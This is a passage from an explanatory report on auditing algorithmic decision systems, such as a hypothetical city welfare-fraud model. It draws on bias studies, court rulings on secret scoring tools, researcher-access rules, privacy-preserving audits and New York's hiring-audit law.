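The association would need about 1,860 people from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. With 200 volunteers per group, that chance would be only about 15 per cent. It would expect 12 flagged people in one group and 8 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. In roughly one such test in seven, the group with the lower true rate would have more flags. If the gap were smaller, with rates of 5.5 and 4.5 per cent, the association would need about 7,450 people per group.

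The city could truthfully announce that an independent test of 400 claimants had found no significant difference, but a test that small would usually miss a real gap. People who think the city has treated them unfairly are also more likely to volunteer, and if this effect is stronger in one group than the other, the comparison will be wrong however large the sample.

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending among people on parole in Georgia and one predicting health insurance coverage in New York. With a true gap of 7 percentage points between Black and White people, more than 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 people pointed to the wrong group, as did 25 per cent of samples of 500. These rates are higher than the formula predicts, probably because the simulation also redrew the data used to train the model. Querying the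 model with records that lacked one important input could also mislead auditors.

In the same simulations, auditors who got only the counts of right and wrong predictions for each group could reliably estimate the gap from samples of more than 5,000 people, even after the researchers added random noise to protect privacy. Zaccour and colleagues also describe a Dutch investigation of an algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud. The country's human rights institute had only such counts, yet its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

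So the city could protect its claimants' privacy and still allow a useful test by publishing how many people in each group the model flagged and how many of those had done nothing wrong. These counts would cover every claimant, so they would have no sampling error, though critics might still disagree about which measure of fairness to apply. Someone independent would have to check the counts against the city's records, since the city has an interest in the result.

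### How outsiders found the cause of a hospital algorithm's bias

Counts can show a gap without showing its cause. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found both a gap and its cause in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically. The industry estimated that tools of this type were applied to about 200 million people a year.

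Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital to obtain records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They had the algorithm's scores, the insurance data it used and the outcome its makers had trained it to predict, and they could link each patient to later diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a correction, replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

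This happened because the makers wanted to identify patients with the greatest health needs but trained the algorithm to predict medical costs. Costs are easy to measure and usually higher for sicker people, but the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors could all contribute to the difference in spending.

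Outside testing alone would probably have missed this. If a tester had submitted pairs of patients who differed only in race, both patients in each pair would have received the same score, because the algorithm did not use race. Comparing predicted with actual costs would also have revealed no obvious problem. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. A tester who also had medical records could have found the disparity, but might have guessed that the algorithm was inferring race from other details and recommended removing them. Obermeyer and colleagues say the fault was in the label, the outcome that the algorithm learned to predict, so those details did not need to be removed.

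The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced the bias by 84 per cent on one measure. No working model reached the ideal of 46.5 per cent. In the researchers' own experiments, the top-risk group was 26.7 per cent Black with a model trained to predict chronic illness, compared with 14.1 per cent with a model trained on costs. Doctors, who made the final decision for many patients, corrected little of the bias.

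Obermeyer and colleagues needed outside-the-box access to find the cause. They got it from a hospital that used the algorithm, and had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. Claimants' advocates could ask the city for the same kind of access. The city's model may have learned from past investigations, and if investigators looked harder at one group, they will have found more fraud there even if other groups cheated just as often. The model could then predict the results of investigations very accurately and still be a poor guide to who commits fraud.

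### Explanations after the fact

The city might avoid these problems by giving each claimant an explanation of her score. Software can produce one for almost any model after the model has made a decision. Some methods list the inputs that most influenced the result. Others give a counterfactual, a change that would have led to a different result, such as a higher income on a rejected loan application.

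*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations produced after a model's decision work only when the people giving and receiving them want the same thing. A developer looking for errors in her own model wants the most revealing explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan wants one that the customer can't use against it. The bank usually has many to choose from, because different explanations can fit the same decision by a complex model.

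Suppose the welfare model flags a claimant because of three facts in combination: she has moved house three times in two years, her rent takes more than half her income, and she opened her first bank account abroad. If any one of these had been different, the model would not have flagged her. The city therefore has three true counterfactuals to choose from. It can tell her about the house moves and leave out the foreign account, whose use might suggest discrimination, and she can't accuse the city of lying because what it told her is true.

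An examiner could check whether the explanation matches the decision, but this explanation would pass. Bordt and colleagues think examiners would do better to test the decisions themselves. They say a society unwilling to leave the operator any discretion should forbid black-box models and use ones people can understand directly. For the welfare model, that could mean using the ten-item scorecard, which would show the claimant everything that counted against her.

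They may go too far in suggesting that after-the-fact explanations are "pointless or even harmful" in such disputes. If the claimant has moved house only once, an explanation that mentions three moves exposes a mistake in her record, and she can ask the city to correct it. But the explanation doesn't show whether the model treats people like her fairly, and neither she nor a court should accept it as evidence of fairness.

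### People are opaque too

Zerilli and colleagues (2019), cited by Müller, argue that critics hold machines to a stricter standard of transparency than people. A caseworker who finds a claim suspicious can't describe what happened in her brain, and the reasons she gives may be ones she thought of afterwards. Müller answers that people don't demand complete transparency of each other, only enough justification for the situation, and that they expect far more in a courtroom than in everyday life.

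The objection is right that the city shouldn't reject the welfare model merely because no one fully understands it. The city has to compare the model with the alternative, which is caseworkers who have prejudices of their own. The model is easier to examine in one way, because a tester can run the same claim a thousand times with small changes, while a caseworker would notice the repetition. But a biased caseworker affects only the claims she handles, and colleagues may disagree with her, whereas a fault in the model would affect all 10,000 claimants. That is a good reason to demand more evidence before using the model. The city should still test its caseworkers' decisions for the same gaps between groups.

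### Who would read the evidence?

Good access does not help if nobody competent uses it. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that holding an algorithm to account requires a critical and informed audience. They describe the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions that anyone could inspect. According to its developers, very few people looked at the documentation, and the model's openness made people less inclined to challenge its results. The second claim rests on the developers' impressions, but it is plausible because people may assume that someone else has already checked the model.

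Even insiders may not understand a whole model. A developer of Pensim2, a pensions model, said he had no idea how colleagues had arrived at some of its numbers. Pensim2's outside reviewers included the United States Congressional Budget Office, which used the same type of model. The office had the right expertise, but Kemper and Kolkman doubt that an organisation would question an approach it relies on itself.

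The claimants' association would need both a statistician and a benefits adviser to examine the welfare model, and would need them again each time the company retrained it. The statistician could tell the association how many records to ask for, but might accept the label "fraud" without question. The adviser would be more likely to notice that the label included people who had filled in a confusing form wrongly.

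## Trade secrets, contracts and control over access

Suppose the claimants' association has found a statistician and a benefits adviser, who ask to examine the welfare model. The city replies that its contract with the software company forbids it to share the details, and the company replies that its scoring method is a trade secret. The two experts could submit invented claims through the city's website and see the results, but the terms of use forbid that. These obstacles have different legal bases, and some are much easier to overcome than others.

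### How a trade secret claim works

The law protects a trade secret only while its owner keeps it hidden, whereas an inventor who wants a patent has to publish the invention. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out the EU's definition of a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or easily available to people who work in the field, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

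Texas law is similar. The Texas Attorney General, whose office decides whether public bodies can withhold records, expects "specific factual evidence" that something is a trade secret. In one decision, the office told a school district to release information unless a legal exception applied, regardless of any agreement the district had made. By that reasoning, the city cannot make ordinary information secret by signing a confidentiality clause.

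The weights in the welfare model could well qualify as a trade secret, but the questions on the claim form could not, since every claimant has seen them. The false positive rate is a harder case. It may have commercial value because it is secret, if a bad figure would deter other cities from buying the model, but that is a poor reason for the law to protect it.

Even when a trade secret claim is valid, a judge or an expert may still be allowed to see the secret. Under the EU's rules for lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, a court can let only a few people see documents, close the hearing and publish its judgment with passages removed. At least one person from each side and the lawyers must keep access. American courts can also order disclosure. In United States v. Ellis, a court made Cybergenetics, which sells DNA analysis software, show its code to the defence.

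### Four rulings on secret systems

Courts have treated secrecy very differently. Of the four rulings discussed here, the most lenient toward secrecy concerned Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, Northpointe's risk-assessment tool, which rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to a total of eleven years, six of them in confinement.

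Northpointe would not reveal how COMPAS weighed Eric Loomis's answers. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because he could not check the scores. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The vote was seven to none, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The court reasoned that Loomis could verify the 21 questions and answers attached to his report, such as the number of times the police had arrested him, and could use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. It added that he and the sentencing judge had seen the same copy of the assessment.

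That last point is weak, because it means only that neither of them could check the scores. Checking the answers doesn't help much either, because if COMPAS gave twelve past arrests twice the weight that the evidence justified, Loomis would still have found no errors in his list of answers.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin did limit the use of COMPAS scores. A score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community, and every report that includes one must carry written warnings, including that the developer has withheld the weighting and that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful, but still can't tell whether a particular score is too high or too low. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, leaving the ruling in place without endorsing it (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v.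 Wisconsin*).

A month earlier, a group of teachers in Texas had done better. From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS. Roughly, the model compared the growth in a teacher's pupils' test scores with the state average. The district divided the result by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five categories. A teacher who scored −1.99 was rated "below" average and one who scored −2.01 "well below", though the difference between the two scores was meaningless. The district wanted to remove at least 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

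SAS refused to show its code to the teachers or the district, and the district never checked the scores it received. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes happened, but said it could not correct one teacher's score without paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's.

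In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas relied on an older case about two air traffic controllers. They had lost their jobs over a drug test and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples had been destroyed. An appeal court held that they had a right to test the samples themselves, and the Houston judge thought that teachers had the same right to test their scores. The district objected that the constitution did not entitle the teachers to SAS's trade secrets. The judge agreed, but said that the district still could not violate its employees' rights to protect those secrets. The proper remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

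The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas decided only that the teachers' claim about fair procedure, which was based on their being unable to check the model, could go to trial. It dismissed their other claims, including the claim that EVAAS was too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers. One of the teachers' experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with effectiveness, at least as tests measure it, and the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The district settled later that year, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*. The American Federation of Teachers said in its press release that the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

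The third case, which involved no trade secret, concerned SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked records from many public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, and The Hague District Court (2020) found it hard to imagine any personal data that the list left out. Civil society groups sued, and the state refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, even to the judges, because citizens might then adjust their behaviour.

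The state told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that only compared existing records. The court said it could not assess this claim because it had received nothing it could verify. It accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the government was entitled to use data to look for it. But SyRI had run only in so-called problem districts, and without knowing the indicators, the court could not tell whether the safeguards were enough to stop the system from linking poverty or an immigrant background with fraud. It ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life, partly because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

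The judges in The Hague left the government room to keep some information secret. They objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" to the lack of other safeguards to make up for it. For example, no independent body reviewed a SyRI project before it began, and the committee that advised on projects consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud. A future law could presumably keep the indicators from the public if an independent reviewer saw all of them.

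The Court of Justice of the European Union required something close to this in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as unable to pay. The information Dun & Bradstreet then gave her about her score suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained itself properly. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the company had done enough, and CK was still trying to get her explanation more than five years after the ruling.

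The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of how the system actually used their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the material to the data protection regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which normally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

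A company giving an explanation of the "different data" kind can choose whichever true explanation suits it best, a weakness that Bordt and colleagues identified. A regulator who holds the full method can at least check whether the company left out a more revealing one. The right also covers only decisions that a machine makes alone. The hypothetical city would point out that its fraud team, not the model, decides whether to suspend a payment.

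| Case | Who kept the method secret, and why | Who outside saw it | What the court did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis (2016) | Northpointe, as a trade secret | Nobody in the case | Allowed the scores, with limits and written warnings |
| Houston teachers (2017) | SAS, as a trade secret | The teachers' expert, in part | Sent the fair-procedure claim to trial and left the secret alone |
| SyRI (2020) | The Dutch state, to prevent evasion | Nobody in the case | Ruled the legislation unlawful |
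| Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025) | The company, as a trade secret | A regulator or court must see it | Required a decision case by case |

The judges in Houston and The Hague ruled against the systems because nobody could check whether the scores were right, without finding that any score was wrong. This matters to people with no access to a system, who would otherwise have the impossible task of proving that it is faulty before they could see the evidence. If the lack of a check is itself unlawful, the owner must either let someone examine the system or lose the right to use it.

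One drawback is that a court could stop a city from using an accurate model, and the caseworkers who replaced it might treat claimants worse. But the owner, unlike the claimants, can prevent this by letting a regulator or an expert bound to confidentiality examine the model.

Loomis lost on much the same complaint, largely because the Wisconsin judges believed that his scores had been one factor among several. The Houston district made the same argument, but the judge did not believe that a hearing officer could freely ignore the number that the district used to define "ineffective". A city that wants to keep its model secret therefore has a strong incentive to call the score mere advice. To test that claim, the city should have to disclose how often its fraud team drops a flagged case before suspending the payment.

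### When the buyer can't look either

Houston's school district dismissed people based on a calculation it was not allowed to see. Many deployers are in a similar position. An outsider who persuades one to cooperate may gain very little, because it has no access to share.

The best figures come from finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that third parties supplied a third of the AI uses that firms reported. According to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, the share had been 17 per cent in 2022, and nearly half of the firms using AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of it. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness listed managers' understanding of their models among the main risks, perhaps especially where a third party provides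 the models.

The two regulators have since repeated the exercise in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). They found that 53 per cent of the AI systems that matter most to firms are third-party (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). The earlier figure of 33 per cent covered all uses of AI, however minor, so the two figures can't be read as a rise. But firms clearly depend on suppliers for important systems as well as trivial ones. Banks are large customers with regulators behind them, and if they struggle to understand what they buy, a city's benefits office is unlikely to do better.

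Buyers have the most power before they sign. The city could have required the company to accept outside audits, keep records of every model version, and hand over test results on request. Once the contract is running and the old system is gone, the company can refuse or charge for each of these. A public body that signs without such terms gives away access that, in a sense, belonged to the claimants. The Houston ruling at least puts the risk on the buyer, because a court may stop it from using a system it cannot defend.

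Some governments have also limited their own power to demand source code. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each government from requiring access to source code owned by a company from another member country, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of selling or using the software. Regulators and courts can still demand the code for a specific investigation or case, with safeguards against leaks. A law requiring every supplier of welfare models to submit its code to an auditor in advance could well breach this clause. A regulator following up a complaint could demand the code without breaching it, but people often need access before they have grounds to complain.

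These clauses do less harm than critics sometimes fear. The agreement's digital chapter does not apply to government procurement, so a city can still ask for the code in its own contract. The clause covers code and algorithms, but not training data, test results or records of use. Obermeyer and colleagues used such records to find the fault in the hospital algorithm without the manufacturer's help.

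### Bans and legal threats

Researchers without access to a system's internal workings can often still test it as a customer would, but companies can use their terms of service to stop them. The terms for AI models commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards or working out how the model operates, things that many testers do.

In August 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of researchers at New York University who were studying political advertising. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements they saw and sent them to the researchers. Facebook said that the project threatened users' privacy and cited its obligations under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the order allowed for research in the public interest.

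Criminal law is less of a threat to researchers than it was. In 2020 a federal court in Washington ruled that academics who planned to use fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination would not commit a computer crime merely by breaking the sites' terms. But a company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. Those risks may deter researchers whose work depends on one platform, though nobody can count how many studies are never started as a result.

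### The companies' case

The companies do have legitimate reasons for refusing access, and privacy is the most serious. The records behind the welfare model include bank statements and family details, and claimants have not agreed to let outsiders read them. Facebook had also seen research access misused when an academic at Cambridge collected data on millions of its users through a personality quiz and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

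Security is also a concern. A person who repeatedly tries to make a companion chatbot encourage self-harm may be testing it or looking for a way to hurt someone, and the company sees the same messages in both cases. If it exempts everyone who claims to be a researcher, people with worse motives will make the same claim.

Companies also have reason to fear for their intellectual property, even when a tester sees only scores. Suppose the city replaced its model with a ten-item scorecard that adds a starting value b to the weighted answers:

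score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

A tester who submits a claim with every answer set to zero learns b. Ten more claims, each with a single answer set to one, reveal the ten weights. After eleven queries she could sell an exact copy. Copying a large neural network would take far more queries, and a system that returned only "flag" or "don't flag" would reveal less per query, but the risk would remain.

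These are reasons to choose the examiner carefully and control what she takes away, but they do not show that nobody should examine the system. The company also has about the same interest in avoiding embarrassment whether its other reasons are good or bad. So the best test of a refusal is whether the company would still refuse if the danger it cites were removed.

### Protected researchers and vetted access

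*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue people or close their accounts if they test models in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. Companies could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies. The idea comes from computer security, where many firms already welcome reports from outsiders who break into their products. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) adds proposals for a standard form for reporting flaws and a system for sending the reports to every developer whose model might have the same fault.

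A safe harbour would cost little and would help testers of chatbots straight away. Independent vetting of researchers would also address much of the security objection, because the company would know which users were researchers. But a safe harbour protects only access people already have. It would not have given the Houston teachers the data behind their scores, and a company that makes the promise voluntarily can withdraw it after an unwelcome report.

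The EU has gone further for social media. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for unpublished data from very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them and show that they can keep the data safe. Their project must concern the serious risks that these services pose to society. If the regulator approves, the platform can ask for changes because access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator makes the final decision.

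That is close to the approach the Court of Justice took for CK, because a claim of secrecy leads to a discussion about the form of access rather than an automatic refusal. But the detailed rules only took effect on 29 October 2025, more than two years after the Act began to apply to the largest platforms, so for most of that time researchers had a legal right that they could not use.

The same article gives researchers easier access to data that is already public, but platforms have a poor record of providing it. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made researchers go through burdensome procedures. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing this kind of research. X's terms had forbidden eligible researchers to collect its public data automatically. The fine shows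 that a law can override terms of service, but only for the services it covers, which do not include a city's fraud model.

### An audit in which the data stays put

Privacy-enhancing technologies offer a different answer to the companies. These are methods that let someone compute a result from data without seeing the data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* describes how OpenMined, a nonprofit organisation, has built several of them into software for auditing. In 2023 outside researchers used it to study Dailymotion, a French video platform whose algorithm recommends videos to viewers. They wanted to know whether the algorithm promoted sexually suggestive videos more than others. The audit went as follows:

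1. Dailymotion loaded its real data onto a secure server. The data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm had recommended it.
2. Dailymotion gave the researchers mock data, which they used to write and test their code.
3. The researchers submitted their question, the code and an explanation of exactly what the code would do.
4. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and approved it.
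5. The code ran on the real data, and the researchers received the answer. The data itself never left the server.

The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Because the researchers never saw the data, the two sides could skip the long legal review that such projects usually need.

The result is believable, but the method relied heavily on Dailymotion's goodwill. The company could have rejected the question. It also supplied the data, and this basic set-up could not have detected whether it had left some out. A single favourable finding from a willing company is weak evidence of what would happen if the answer were likely to cause a scandal.

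A later trial dealt with a harder case, in which the auditor also had secrets. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, wanted to be able to test a company's model with questions about dangerous biology, but it could not show the company the questions, and the company could not hand over the model. The institute and Anthropic tried using a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even its operator cannot look into. They put the model and the questions into the enclave, which produced certificates proving that it had run only code that both sides had approved. Anthropic could read that code but not the questions. Once everything was in place, the test took less than two hours.

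This trial used GPT-2, an old model that anybody can download, in place of a secret model, and public biology questions in place of secret ones. According to the paper, the basic research problems are solved, but the method will need significant engineering work before it can handle the largest models. A welfare model is tiny by comparison, so its size should not be an obstacle.

### Refusals that lose their excuse

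The claimants' association could use the Dailymotion method almost unchanged. Its statistician would write code to count how many honest and how many dishonest claimants the model flagged, and how many of each it did not, in each of two groups. Zaccour and colleagues tested similar counts. The bank statements would stay on the city's server. A competitor could not rebuild the model from the eight totals, and a fraudster could not learn from them how to avoid it. If a total was so small that it might identify someone, the software could add a little random noise to it, a technique called differential privacy.

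If the city or the company still refused, it could not cite privacy, security or intellectual property as a reason. It might say the work costs too much, which could be true of a small supplier but is hard to accept from a city that can afford to investigate 490 honest people. It might also refuse because it does not want anyone to know the answer.

Some refusals would remain reasonable, because a researcher could reconstruct the full ten-item scorecard from the scores of eleven carefully chosen claims. Questions that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination, so somebody has to keep track of them all. The method is also less suited to open-ended exploration. An examiner who has practised only on mock data and can submit only questions she has already thought of may never notice that the label "fraud" includes people who filled in a form wrongly.

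An examiner also can't be sure from eight numbers that the city loaded the right records or that the company provided the model it actually uses. OpenMined has proposed checks that would stop an owner from deleting records or swapping in a different model for the audit. Until such checks exist, the examiner needs another way to confirm what she is testing, such as comparing the server's records with the letters claimants have received.

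In every OpenMined deployment that *Enabling External Scrutiny* describes, the owner could reject any question. The paper therefore calls for the law to force owners to accept important projects they would rather decline. Its example is a bill in the US Congress, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would make social media companies open their data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved. A similar law for welfare models could let the city object to a question only if it showed an independent body which secret the answer would reveal.

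## Who audits, who pays and what mandatory audits achieved

Suppose a new law requires the hypothetical city to commission an annual audit of its welfare model. Five firms apply. One has a reputation for finding faults, and another has never failed a client. If the law requires only that the auditor be independent, the city can pick whichever firm it likes, and the claimants under investigation have no say in the choice.

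### Whom the auditor works for

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the audited organisation, following a 2022 paper by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. In a first-party audit, an organisation's own staff examine its systems. In a second-party audit, the organisation hires a contractor, such as the consultancy Deloitte or a small firm that specialises in bias audits. In a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the organisation. An example is the 2016 investigation of risk scores in American courts by the news outlet ProPublica.

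Laws and scholars often use "third-party" more loosely, to mean any outside auditor, even one the client pays. All five firms bidding for the city's work are third parties in this sense, but the winner will conduct a second-party audit under the stricter definition.

### What it costs to report a failure

Suppose the winning firm makes a profit of $10,000 a year from the audit and hopes to keep the city as a client for five more years. If failing the model carries a 60 per cent chance of losing the client, an honest failing report costs the firm, on average,

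0.6 × $50,000 = $30,000.

Suppose also that a false pass has a 2 per cent chance of coming to light, and that the scandal would cost the firm $500,000. A dishonest report then costs

0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000.

These figures are invented, but the firm has a financial reason to lie whenever the first cost is larger than the second. A reformer can reduce the first cost by having someone other than the city choose the auditor, or increase the second by checking audits more often and punishing false ones more heavily.

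Many auditors would report honestly anyway, but the city can get a favourable report without anyone lying. The five firms may sincerely disagree about how to measure bias, and the city can hire the one with the most lenient method. Vague legal standards make this easier. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of very broad risks to fundamental rights, and the AI Now Institute thinks this breadth lets auditors concentrate on whatever threatens their interests least.

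Finance provides evidence of the problem. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake.

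### New York's hiring law

New York City passed Local Law 144 at the end of 2021. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays.

The law applies to automated tools that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotion. Each year, an employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups, and must publish a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates that it will use the tool to assess them. The auditor may not have a financial stake in the employer, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

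The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a hiring tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio, which is their selection rate divided by the men's, is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing the number, though the employer may be breaking other discrimination laws.

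In practice, employers decide whether the law covers their tools. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. So two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. An employer that wants to avoid an audit has reason to say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among many, and job applicants can't check whether that is true.

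### The search for the audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 13 of the 18 audit reports were distinct, because several employers had posted the same report from their software supplier. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

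Wright and colleagues say that nobody can know how many of the roughly 95 per cent of employers without an audit were breaking the law. An employer without one might not use such tools, might have decided that its tool wasn't covered, or might be ignoring the law. They call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers who comply but not those who don't. Of the 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants.

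Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues suggest that clients do this because the fine for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

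If so, the public would get a misleading picture even if every auditor were honest. Suppose 100 employers commission honest audits and half of their tools fall below 0.8. If 20 of the 50 employers with good results publish them, and only one of the 50 with bad results does, the public sees 20 favourable reports and one unfavourable one. To fix this, the city would need to receive every report directly from the auditor.

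### When an audit makes a system look better than it is

A weak or narrow audit can amount to audit washing even if all its numbers are accurate. Gerchick and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They argue that these audits evaluate bias incompletely, although employers and software suppliers have described them in ways that suggest they are complete. News outlets had also told readers that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

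One gap they found was missing demographic data, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose 400 men and 400 women state their sex, and a tool selects 200 of the men and 170 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.85. Another 100 men and 100 women leave the question blank, and the tool selects 60 of these men and 20 of these women. The selection rates for all applicants are then 52 per cent for men and 38 per cent for women, so the true ratio is 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues show that many of the tools with acceptable published results could be violating the four-fifths rule once applicants with missing data are counted.

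The required audit also may not reflect how an employer uses the tool. If a tool gives scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top tenth. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 540 men and 460 women score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. Among the top 200 applicants there are about 117 men and 83 women, a ratio of 0.71. The employer could truthfully publish the ratio of 0.85 even though its interview list fell below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

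Other audits leave out some groups. The rules let auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Wright and colleagues found that a fifth of the impact ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous people. An audit for the property company Lendlease contained no impact ratios by race. The rules do not require any audit to cover age or disability.

Whether this amounts to audit washing depends partly on what employers say about their results. An employer can do what the law requires by publishing the table without comment, but if it cites the table as proof of a fair hiring process, it claims far more than the audit tested, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to notice.

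### Who enforced it

Vilda Vera Mayuga, who ran the enforcing department, told the city council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. She described an "education-first approach" and said there had not been many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the department's first two years of enforcement had been ineffective. His staff rang the city's helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*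 reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, including doubts about whether some auditors were independent. All 32 came from lists of employers known to have published audits, so the review could not identify employers that had published nothing.

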